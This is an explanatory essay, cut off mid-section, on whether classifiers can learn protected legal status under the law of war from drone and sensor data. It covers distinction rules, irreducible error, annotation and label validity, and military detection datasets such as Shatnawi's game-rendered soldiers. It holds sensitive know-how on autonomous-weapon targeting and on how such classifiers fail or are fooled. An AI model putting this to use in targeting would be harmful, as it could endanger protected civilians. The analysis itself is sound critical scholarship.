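# Can legal protected status in armed conflict be learned from sensor data?

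## What does the law of war ask an attacker to recognise?

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. One of its basic principles is distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at lawful targets. IHL protects civilians from direct attack, as well as fighters who have surrendered, are wounded and helpless, or are already in enemy hands. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, describes how militaries are now bringing artificial intelligence into targeting. Whether a program could learn to recognise protected people from images, video and other sensor readings depends a good deal on computer vision, but first on what the protected statuses are. Some are facts about a person's body or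 behaviour, while others are closer to facts about an enlistment record.

### The rules of Additional Protocol I

Most of the rules on distinction are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. AP I applies to international armed conflicts, which are mainly wars between states.

Under Article 43, a party's armed forces consist of all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party. Their members are combatants, except for medical personnel and chaplains. Combatants have the right to fight, and the enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep, unless they are hors de combat (out of the fight). The definition of a combatant does not mention weapons, dress or dangerousness. The ICRC therefore concludes in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009)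 that members of a state's regular forces are not civilians, whatever their job. National law normally determines who is a member. Membership ends when a soldier leaves active duty and returns to civilian life, as reservists do when the army stands them down.

Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related categories, such as inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. The definition therefore gives an attacker no positive mark of a civilian to look for. Under the same paragraph, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, but the paragraph does not specify how much doubt triggers this duty.

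Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under the ICRC's test, whether an act counts as direct participation in hostilities (DPH) depends on the harm it is likely to do, how directly it causes that harm, and whether it is designed to help one side against the other. On the ICRC's reading, the loss of protection also covers preparation for the act and the journey there and back, after which the civilian is again protected from attack.

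Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat. A person is hors de combat if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that they cannot defend themselves. In each case they must also refrain from any hostile act and not try to escape. The article covers people whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat and people whom the attacker *should* recognise as such in the circumstances, so an honest failure to notice is not a complete excuse.

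How much an attacker should notice is debatable. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot tell targets apart, argues that the standard depends on the attacker's vantage point. On its account, the law requires less of a helicopter crew than of infantry clearing a trench, because the crew cannot hear screams or look at a man before firing, as the infantry can. The article relies on the Rendulic Rule, a principle from a war-crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Austria, Australia and Algeria said much the same when they joined AP I, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, an official record of the treaty's parties and their declarations.

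That argument is sound, but Article 57 limits it. People who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor otherwise under special protection. An attacker who could have looked more closely, and chose not to, has not done everything feasible. Under Algeria's declaration, what is feasible depends on the information and means available, so the limit is somewhat flexible. Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Recognition is therefore a continuing task, because a man correctly identified as a lawful target at launch may then drop his rifle and raise his hands.

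Article 44(3) makes recognition somewhat easier for attackers by obliging combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and during military operations preparing for one. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during each engagement and while visible to the enemy as they deploy for an attack. Australia has declared that it interprets "visible" to include visible through binoculars, infra-red or image-intensification devices, so for at least one state the duty already depends partly on what sensors can detect.

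A fighter who breaks this duty remains a combatant, though he may forfeit the right to be a prisoner of war if captured. The ICRC points out that treating him as a civilian would reward irregular forces for hiding among civilians. A uniform is therefore evidence of membership, often very good evidence, but it does not make someone a member. Article 37 presupposes that such evidence can be false. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status, but allows camouflage and decoys.

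### States outside the treaty, and wars inside states

AP I has 175 parties in the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye do not appear in the list. All six must still respect distinction, because customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, binds them without a treaty. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's entry *Civilians* notes that the ICRC's study of customary law includes both the definition of civilians and the rule on direct participation.

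The disagreements concern borderline cases, including which rule applies when a target's status is in doubt. The US Department of Defense long maintained that a presumption of civilian status was neither legally required nor advisable in operations. It reversed that position in 2023, as Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) records. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the revised manual recognises a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

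Fewer written rules cover conflicts between a state and an armed group inside it. Article 3 of all four Geneva Conventions, reproduced in OpenCasebook's *Law of Non-International Armed Conflict*, protects people who take no active part in the hostilities, including soldiers who have laid down their arms and anyone who can no longer fight because of sickness, wounds or detention. Additional Protocol II, also of 1977, repeats the rule that civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Neither text defines a civilian. They also do not give rebels combatant status, because states do not want to give their own insurgents a right to fight.

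Sources disagree about whether a rebel fighter is protected from attack between battles. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats members of armed groups by default as civilians who take part in hostilities, and who lose protection only while they take a direct part. On that view, a guerrilla at home with his family is protected when no operation is under way. The ICRC argues instead that an armed group is the army of a non-state party, so its members are not civilians. It counts as members only people with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. On this view, the government's forces may attack such a person at home for as long as he keeps the role. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and people who make or smuggle weapons away from specific operations do not count as members, however much the group depends on them.

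Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, objects that the test treats the two sides unequally. A government's supply troops are lawful targets at any time, while people who do the same work for the rebels generally are not. The complaint has force as a point about fairness between the parties, but the ICRC had a practical reason for basing the test on function. Armed groups seldom have enlistment papers, people may be affiliated with them through family or clan, and some of the people around them had no choice. A wider test would have to rest on a looser idea of belonging, and the ICRC rejects abstract affiliation and family ties as criteria because they invite error and abuse.

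The ICRC accepts that a person's combat function may be evident from visible signs, such as a uniform or certain weapons, or from behaviour, such as repeatedly taking part in attacks. Behavioural evidence takes time to gather. An attacker also cannot infer what people will be wearing from the type of conflict. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* acknowledges that some fighters in wars between states do not wear uniforms, and that some internal wars are fought between clearly recognisable forces.

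### What each status depends on

Put side by side, the rules turn on quite different kinds of fact.

| Person | Lawful target? | What the status depends on | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier in a state's armed forces | Yes | Membership | Discharge; surrender, incapacity or capture |
| Army medic or chaplain | No | Membership together with role | Harmful acts outside that role |
| Fighter in a non-state armed group, on the ICRC's test | Yes | Role (continuous combat function) | Giving up the role; surrender, incapacity or capture |
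| Civilian | No | Absence of membership | Joining the forces; direct participation in hostilities |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, for that time | Conduct | The end of the act and the return from it; surrender, incapacity or capture |
| Fighter who surrenders | No | An expressed intention | A hostile act or an attempt to escape |
| Fighter whom wounds or sickness have incapacitated | No | Bodily condition | Recovery; a hostile act or an attempt to escape |
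| Captured fighter | No | Being in enemy hands | Release; a hostile act or an attempt to escape |

Of these, membership is the hardest to judge from a picture alone, because people doing the same work can look the same but differ in legal status. An unarmed army cook is a lawful target because he is a member of the armed forces. A cook who works beside him for a civilian catering contractor is a civilian. Under the ICRC's test, someone who only cooks for a rebel group is also a civilian, even within earshot of the fighting.

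Conversely, a weapon can mislead an attacker, because some armed people are protected from attack. Drone footage of a shopkeeper firing a rifle at marauding soldiers to stop them looting and killing would show a man shooting at troops, but he remains a protected civilian. The ICRC holds that necessary and proportionate force against such unlawful violence is not direct participation in hostilities, since its purpose is not to help one army against another. AP I also allows civil defence workers, who do jobs such as firefighting and rescue, to carry light personal weapons to keep order or defend themselves without losing their protection.

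Sometimes an attacker can see an act clearly and still not know the person's legal status. Article 42 forbids attacks on a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress during the descent, but it does not protect airborne troops. Two people descending under the same kind of parachute can therefore differ in status because of what happened in the aircraft before they jumped.

### Autonomous weapons and classifiers

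An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or radar reflections, and it strikes when the readings match its target profile, the set of readings that makes it treat something as a target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* finds that the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all use versions of this definition, which is broad enough to include weapons without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as crude examples. It also includes ships' close-in guns, which shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Militaries have mostly used such weapons against objects like missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under the watch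 of an operator who can intervene. A program that only advises a human on targets falls outside the definition, although it may use the same recognition software.

That software is often a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new inputs to categories. Developers collect many inputs, such as photographs of people, and human annotators label each one "soldier" or "civilian". These labels are the ground truth, the answers the developers treat as correct. In training, the program guesses a label for each photograph, and an algorithm measures how far the guess is from the annotator's label and adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the next guess comes a little closer. After many rounds, the program can give a score to a photograph from outside the training set, for example 0.8 for "soldier", and the developers choose the score above which the answer counts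 as yes. They then test the classifier on labelled photographs that they kept out of training, because a program can do well on its training examples by memorising them. This test measures agreement with the labels, so if the annotators mislabelled the contractor's cook as a soldier, it counts the same mistake by the classifier as a correct answer.

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish them. If a test set shows 100 lawful targets and 900 protected people, the classifier might mark 90 of the lawful targets as targets, along with 45 of the protected people. Those 45 are false positives, and the 10 lawful targets it misses are false negatives. The classifier is right about 945 of the 1,000 people, or 94.5 per cent, yet one in three of the people it marks as targets (45 out of 135) is protected. The developers can require a higher score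 before the program marks someone as a target, which will usually reduce the false positives and increase the false negatives. Whether a result is a false positive also depends on whether the law protects the person, not on whether the label describes them accurately. If the program labels a soldier who has just surrendered "soldier", the label is accurate, but a weapon that treats "soldier" as "target" has still made a false positive.

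### Whose duty it is

These duties fall on people. Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, and the ICRC's summary of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* states that the humans who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with IHL. Defenders of autonomous weapons start from the same premise. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that distinction regulates the use of weapons, so a commander can lawfully use an undiscriminating weapon by choosing carefully where to send it. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for armour, for example, poses little danger in an area without such vehicles.

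According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which person or object will trigger it, or exactly when and where, and so has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC therefore dates the attack from activation, though it acknowledges that others date it differently. This judgement is harder to make about people than about tanks, because a person's status can change within seconds, and after activation there may be no human in a position to notice the change and cancel the strike. A commander who sends such a weapon against people therefore relies on the classifier to detect such changes, and has to know beforehand how often it will miss them among the people and in the conditions where it will operate.

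## What would it mean to learn a legal status from sensor data?

A classifier can learn a legal status only as far as the status affects what the sensors record. Let X be the sensor data about a person, such as a few minutes of drone video, and let Y be that person's status, either "target" (someone the attacker may lawfully attack) or "protected". For a recording x, let p(x) be the probability that Y = target given X = x. If a thousand people in a war would produce exactly the recording x, and 300 of them are lawful targets, then p(x) is 0.3.

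### The lowest achievable error

Suppose a program must give one answer for recording x. If it answers "target", it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). If it answers "protected", it is wrong with probability p(x). It can do no better than pick the answer with the smaller risk, so its chance of error on that recording is at least min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). Averaging over all the recordings the program will meet gives the limit:

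lowest achievable error = average of min(p(X), 1 − p(X))

The Bayes error, or irreducible error, is the error that even the best possible classifier would make because people with different statuses can produce the same sensor data. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) stress in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that this error depends on the distribution of the data and limits any machine-learning model.

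Imagine 100 clips of men digging beside a road. In 30 of them the men are laying bombs, and in the other 70 they are repairing a drainage ditch, but the clips look alike in every respect that the camera records. Here p(x) is 0.3 for every clip. A program that answers "protected" every time makes 30 mistakes, and one that answers "target" every time makes 70. Picking 30 clips at random and calling those the bombers does worse than it sounds: on average it catches 9 bomb-laying crews, misses 21 and condemns 21 repair crews, which makes 42 mistakes. The best rule is to call nobody a target, and that hardly needs a classifier. (The count treats a missed bomber and a dead ditch-digger as equal mistakes. How sure an attacker must be before firing is a separate matter.)

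More clips of the same sort do not help the program tell which men have the bombs. They only improve its estimate of the 30 per cent, which will typically be off by four or five percentage points with 100 clips and by about half a point with 10,000. The program's scores may still be well calibrated, which means that among the cases it scores at 0.3, about 30 per cent really are targets. As Ushio and colleagues note, a program that gives everyone the overall average is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration therefore does not prove that a system can tell two people apart.

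Adding another sensor can reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a metal detector on a second drone responds at 27 of the 30 bomb sites and at 7 of the 70 ditches, where the crew is laying a pipe. Calling only those 34 sites targets produces 7 false positives and 3 misses, so the total falls from 30 mistakes to 10. A message from the district office that it has sent a repair crew to a certain stretch of road could also reduce mistakes, without any sensor. "Irreducible" therefore always means irreducible for a given X. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the two kinds of uncertainty that researchers usually distinguish, illustrates this with two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once the learner has a second.

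A model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more examples, as the same introduction points out. Extra measurements can also make an individual case less clear. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the example of a home that looks almost certain not to sell. Adding the fact that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the odds closer to even. Similarly, an intercepted phone call could make a model less certain about a man who looked harmless on video.

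### Four causes of failure

In the digging example, the missing fact was underground. Classifiers also fail for other reasons, and engineers can do much more about some than others.

Sometimes the scene contains the decisive cue but the image has too little detail to show it, as when a detonator wire is thinner than a pixel. Better cameras, flying lower and watching for longer solve much of this problem, and machines can sometimes use detail that people cannot see. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of test photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. When researchers asked around 50 people per image to name the object in the shrunken version, their answers were uncertain enough to suggest a fairly high minimum error. Yet Ushio and colleagues report that an image-recognition model had an error of only 0.05 per cent on a two-class version of the task, which is below that estimated minimum. The model could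 be scored fairly because the correct answers did not depend on what people could see in the shrunken images; the collectors had found the photographs by searching for the object's name before shrinking them. A military developer would likewise need correct answers from a better source than the blurred image.

Distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use, is harder to fix permanently. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video, encountered it early. According to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, its developers trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, then had to do further rounds of work because the trial area was different. Even if the scenery stays the same, p(x) may change. Once the bombers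 have left a province, for example, the same clip of digging almost certainly shows a ditch. Fresh data and retraining help, but opponents can make the system unreliable again by changing their behavior. If bombers learn that it spares crews with drainpipes, they will bring drainpipes. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, observes that opponents in combat work hard to defeat any prior assumption about how they will behave.

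A sharper camera does not help when a person's legal status leaves no trace in the data, as with the army cook and the civilian contractor's cook at the next stove. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example. If researchers record how far cars travel in a given time but not their speed, recording more cars will not show why the distances differ. Afina (2024) gives a wartime example in *Combat Code Compliance*, a thesis on how IHL applies to the development of targeting software. Ukrainians can report Russian troop movements through Diia, a government app built for tasks such as paying taxes. On video, a woman reporting a tank column looks the same as a woman texting her sister. Afina adds that even proof that she uses the app would not settle her status, because an attacker would also have to consider whether her report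 mattered enough to count as direct participation.

Technology can help here only by providing a different kind of information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) calls this uncertainty "mechanism-reducible", meaning that no amount of data from the setting where a system operates will remove it, but a single sample from elsewhere may. For example, an engineer with a spade could find out in an afternoon what is in the holes, which ten thousand more clips of digging would not show.

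The remaining cause is unreliable labels. If the training labels are wrong, a better model reproduces their errors more faithfully, and a better camera does not correct them.

### Who decides that a person in a training image was a civilian?

Suppose the annotators of the 100 clips have heard that the road is dangerous and label every clip "target". A classifier that always outputs "target" will have a measured error of zero, but it will be wrong about 70 of the clips. It has learned the probability that an annotator *calls* someone a target, not p(x).

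*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats such difficulties as problems of measurement. Researchers can measure a person's height more or less directly with a ruler, but they can't observe socioeconomic status, so they infer it from a proxy such as income. Social scientists test such a measure for reliability, which is whether it gives the same result when repeated, and validity, which is whether it captures what it is meant to. Legal status in war is more like socioeconomic status than height, and a high score on clips kept out of training is mostly evidence of reliability.

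One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But the police arrest some innocent people and never arrest some offenders. Another program that also counts arrests would agree with COMPAS, so comparing the two would not reveal this fault.

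The cheapest labels for a targeting system would come from annotators looking at the images. They see the same input X as the classifier and often little else, so they infer status from clothes, a beard, a rifle or the reputation of the district. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide annotators' errors into those caused by the item itself (blur, or an object in the way), those caused by an annotator's lasting tendencies or lack of expertise, and lapses from fatigue or distraction. Taking the majority answer from several annotators per image deals well with lapses and fairly well with individual tendencies, but it fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If all the annotators treat camouflage trousers as the mark of a fighter, they will unanimously mislabel farmers who wear army surplus trousers.

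What the annotators were asked to label also matters. Suchman reports that people working on Project Maven hand-labelled 150,000 images using 38 categories, and that the Department of Defense disclosed little about the categories beyond their number. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the annotators were marking trucks and people or making something closer to a legal judgement.

An army might instead label its training data from its own operations, using the people it has struck as examples of targets. Strike records often do not establish who the dead were. Suchman cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of 3,341 people killed in drone attacks in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The count lists 52 as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. The remaining 2,565, more than three quarters, are listed only as "other". If a developer labelled all of these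 as targets, 22 per cent of the dead in the training set would be labelled protected. Labelling them all as protected would raise the share to 98 per cent. The choice would determine most of what the classifier learned, and the developer could not tell from the video which choice was right.

Strike labels also have the same weakness as arrest data, because they record whom the army attacked, just as arrests record whom the police caught. People wrongly killed are labeled as targets, and fighters nobody noticed are either missing from the data or labeled as civilians.

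Even if lawyers knew all the facts, they would not always agree on a label. Those who follow the ICRC and those who follow the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law would give different labels to an image of the guerrilla at home between operations. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, lists several such disputes in a 2019 policy note, including the meaning of direct participation, the criteria for deciding a person's status and the evidence an attacker needs to set aside the presumption that someone is a civilian.

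Machine-learning practice handles this kind of disagreement badly. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a long-standing assumption that each item has one true label, and a widespread habit of removing disagreement from the data. If annotators labelled the guerrilla by majority vote, the make-up of the annotation team would settle a question of treaty interpretation. Averaging the labels would be no better, because if half the lawyers said "target", the score of 0.5 would measure disagreement among lawyers rather than anything about the man.

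*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats annotators' disagreement as a limit on attainable accuracy in emotion recognition. For legal status, a government can raise that limit by adopting one reading of the law and training its annotators to apply it. The annotators will then disagree less and the classifier will score higher, but people who hold a different reading will regard some attacks based on answers scored as correct as unlawful killings. Jacobs and Wallach advise stating which understanding of a contested concept a measurement uses. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, find that machine-learning researchers tend to skip this step and go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument. They study the testing of generative AI, but a developer who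 goes straight from the word "civilian" to an annotation screen skips the same step.

Good labels are possible, but they would have to rest on evidence from outside the image, such as enlistment records, captures, or investigations on the ground after an attack. Such evidence exists mainly for people who have been captured or investigated, and the rest of the population may not look or behave like them.

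### Appearance and conduct

Labels are most reliable when the category is defined by appearance. An annotator can check "person holding a rifle" by looking at the image, and annotators who disagree can look more closely. IHL rarely defines categories of people this way. The advocacy group Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. The emblem worn by medical staff is the closest thing to a legal mark that a camera might detect, but it only displays their protection, which they have even without it.

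A civilian loses protection through conduct, which *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes as specific involvement in acts of hostility. Whether digging is an act of hostility depends on what goes into the hole and why. A classifier could therefore recognise digging almost perfectly without making the 30 bomb-laying crews any easier to pick out. Suchman similarly argues that claims for precision weapons confuse how accurately a weapon hits the person designated with whether that person was a legitimate target.

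For this reason, some intelligence officials hope to identify enemies by their conduct. Suchman quotes a technologist at the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, who said in a presentation that where friend and enemy look the same, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible." She objects that the software translates activity into movement, and movement into changes between video frames, so it does not record actions. The objection is fair, but the data can still be useful, since an hour of movement can contain much more information than a photograph. Somebody still has to establish which movements go with hostile acts, and that requires labels.

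In her 2016 paper, Suchman argues that the fundamental problem is the lack of a definition of a civilian that can be translated into a recognition algorithm, and that IHL does not supply one because AP I defines civilians by what they are not. A machine learning classifier needs examples rather than a written definition, but someone still has to apply a definition to label the examples. Afina proposes that recognition software should only ever identify lawful targets positively and should treat everyone else as protected. This follows the structure of the law and spares developers the hopeless task of describing what a civilian looks like, although they would still have to describe what a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities looks like.

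Suchman also wrote in 2016 that the common-sense reasoning needed for distinction appeared computationally intractable. Ten years of progress in AI have made that judgment less plausible. Her point about definitions does not depend on it, because even a program with excellent common sense would still need the information that the definition leaves out.

### Do humans face the same limits?

Soldiers also judge from evidence, as defenders of autonomous weapons often say. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges critiques that assume human judgement is superior. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan. They ask readers to imagine women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. To spare them,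 a soldier or a machine must recognise that their clothes are ordinary, that they wear no distinctive sign, that they are cutting grass and not digging in, and that the sickles are not rifles.

Trabucco and Heller argue that stress, divided attention and the expectation of meeting an enemy could make a soldier fail at any of these. They also cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to mistake objects in other people's hands for guns. Heller's critics accept part of this. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on his article, credits him with recognizing that human fighters are cognitively and morally flawed.

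The reply is right about irreducible error. The formula holds for any judge who has only X. A soldier who watches the same 100 clips of digging cannot expect to make fewer than 30 mistakes, and fear or lack of sleep may well push the number higher. A machine without those weaknesses could come closer to the limit, but it will inherit them if frightened or suspicious people supplied its labels. A classifier trained on soldiers' identifications can learn their expectation of meeting an enemy and apply it to new cases.

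The reply is much weaker when the soldier has more evidence than the sensor feed contains. A patrol on the road can ask the men what they are doing, look into the hole, recognise the foreman from last week, or wait to see whether water runs through the ditch. Suchman's 2016 paper uses the military term "situational awareness" for this understanding, which a US Army author has defined as covering political, cultural, economic and demographic factors as well as military ones. She argues that IHL presupposes this capacity in soldiers but does not and cannot fully specify it. When an order to attack only combatants works, it does so because the people who receive it already know a good deal about the place and its inhabitants, or can find out.

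Developers can give a machine some of this. Afina argues that more relevant data about the context should help targeting software comply with the law, and Suchman's *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2023) describes US programmes that aim at a comprehensive, real-time picture of whole theatres of operation. A drone crew on another continent, meanwhile, may have little more than the video. That crew's position is closer to a classifier's than critics of autonomous weapons tend to imply. A patrol on the road has a bigger advantage over the classifier than defenders of these weapons tend to allow. Much of that advantage comes from being able to produce new evidence, such as the foreman's answer, which isn't in any database until someone asks him.

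Comparing humans with machines can also misdescribe how armies use AI. The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) summarises Klonowska and Woodcock's argument that the comparison neglects how people and AI systems work together and change how targeting is done. For example, a soldier who receives a score of 0.9 from a classifier may see less reason to walk up the road and ask.

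## Can appearance show who is a soldier and who is a civilian?

Appearance best distinguishes soldiers from civilians in a war between two regular armies. Both sides issue uniforms, helmets and rifles to almost everyone who fights, and most civilians have usually left the front line. Parsa (2024), in *Targeting in International Law*, traces uniforms to seventeenth-century France, where soldiers tied a cloth of one colour around the waist to tell friend from enemy in battle. Armies later found that uniforms also attracted recruits and helped discipline them.

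Parsa goes further and argues that the legal categories of combatant and civilian derive from the uniform, which was the law's original technology for making people visible. This is a persuasive account of how armies came to tell people apart, but it goes too far as a statement of the law, since a soldier who changes into jeans is still a combatant. Parsa is right, though, that the rules become much harder to apply once fighters stop wearing uniforms.

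The usual software for this job is an object detector, a classifier that also draws a box around each thing it finds. In a daylight image, it probably distinguishes soldiers from other people by the mottled colours of camouflage, the outline of a helmet, the bulk of a pack or armoured vest, and the straight line of a rifle. A thermal camera records heat instead of colour, so a warm body stands out from cold ground even at night, but printed camouflage mostly disappears and only the outline of the kit remains. Relying on uniforms is awkward with either camera, because armies design combat clothing to be hard to see.

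### Public datasets of soldiers and civilians

*A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) provides 7,985 images for training detectors on drones. The images contain 14,018 labelled objects in four classes: tank, drone, soldier and people. After training on these images, the YOLOv9c detector reached a mean average precision of 89.6 per cent.

*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full how that figure is calculated. The figure is not the share of people whom the detector labelled correctly. The tester first compares each box from the detector with the boxes that annotators drew, dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover together. A detection counts as correct if the result is above 0.5 and the class is right. A box of the right size can be off to one side by almost a third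 of its width and still pass.

The tester then ranks the detections from most to least confident and works down the list, recording precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose the test images show four soldiers and the detector draws five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth in the ranking are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first soldier, 1 when it finds the second and 0.75 when it finds the third. It never finds the fourth soldier, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69 per cent. Mean average precision is the average of this number over all the classes.

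Shatnawi's 89.6 per cent is therefore an average that includes tanks and drones. The detector's score for soldiers could be as low as 58.4 per cent if it were perfect on the other three classes. The measure also counts a bush labelled "soldier" and a farmer labelled "soldier" as equal mistakes.

The origin of the images is a bigger problem. Operational drones produce few public pictures of soldiers, so Shatnawi staged the soldier images in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The "people" are pedestrians in photographs from Roboflow, a site where developers share image collections. Game graphics differ from photographs in many ways unrelated to soldiering, such as the smoothness of surfaces, the lighting and the lack of camera grain. A detector could therefore get every label right by calling anyone in a rendered scene a soldier and anyone in a photograph a civilian. Testing would not reveal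 this, because the test images are a tenth of the same collection. The detector could also use group size, since soldier images contain an average of 3.3 labelled soldiers and pedestrian images an average of 1.7 people.

The score does not show whether the detector took this shortcut. An easy test would be to stage some civilians in the game, photograph real soldiers from a drone, and run the detector on both. If it labels the game's civilians "soldier" and the real soldiers "people", it has learned to tell game images from real photographs. A fairly simple fix is to train it on soldiers and civilians from both sources. Using game images is reasonable in itself. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) suggests games, films and internet videos as material for teaching weapons to recognise protected people.

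Shatnawi also screened the pedestrian images to keep the civilians visually distinct from the soldiers. This is a natural way to get two clean classes, but it removes the people an attacker is most likely to misjudge, such as hunters and farmers in old army jackets. The test therefore has no hard cases for a detector that really had learned to recognise military clothing.

None of this is evidence about legal status. The 3,240 soldiers are game characters, labeled as soldiers because someone dressed them that way, and have no legal status. The pedestrians are real people who do have one, but the collection procedure does not include checking it. Some of them may be soldiers on leave, who would still be combatants.

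GewisLab's *AMAD-5* is a larger collection, with 34,112 aerial images and separate classes for soldiers (11,773 boxes) and civilians (13,372 boxes). GewisLab explains that the "military vehicle" class combines several types of wheeled equipment, but gives no rule for deciding who is a soldier. Annotators presumably went by clothes and weapons. The collection also has 848 more label files than images, a mismatch that a careful developer would fix before training on it.

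KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images that several research groups use, has seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. It has no class for civilians, so a detector trained on it can only label a farmer as a soldier or ignore him as background. It will learn to ignore him only if the training images happen to include unlabelled people like him.

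At least one battlefield product seems to use similar categories. Euromaidan Press reported in 2024 that a targeting module for small attack drones recognises infantry, cars, minivans and several kinds of military equipment at 150 to 800 metres, and lets the operator choose which target to engage. The list of target types does not include civilians. If "infantry" is the only label for people, an operator who sees it learns little more than that the software has detected a person.

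### How well can detectors find people from the air?

A detector has to find a person before it can classify them, and finding people from the air is still difficult. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 150 papers from the past decade, reports that detectors built for ground-level photographs lose 30 to 50 per cent of their accuracy on aerial images. The loss was larger on VisDrone, a collection of Chinese street scenes filmed by drones from 30 to 100 metres up, than on TinyPerson, which mostly shows crowded beaches where many people are less than 20 pixels in size. Both detectors in that comparison are several years old, so the size of the loss may have changed, though the causes are the same.

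The main cause is altitude. Nguyen and colleagues describe Gorgon Stare, an American surveillance system that could watch a city of 10 by 10 kilometres from a height of 7 kilometres, with each pixel covering about 15 centimetres. From directly overhead, a man whose shoulders are 45 centimetres across would be three pixels wide, and his rifle barrel would be much thinner than one pixel. That is enough to follow him across the city but hardly enough to see what he is wearing. A small drone at 100 metres captures far more detail, but it often looks down on people, so their heads and shoulders hide their chests and whatever is in their hands. Trees, haze and camera movement reduce the detail further.

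Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, measured how much these difficulties affect current software. They tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 new videos, which partners in a European defence project had recorded at a military site in France and near Kongsberg in Norway. Only the partners hold the footage, so none of the detectors can have been trained on it. The detectors had to draw a box around every "person" and every "vehicle", but did not have to tell soldiers from civilians.

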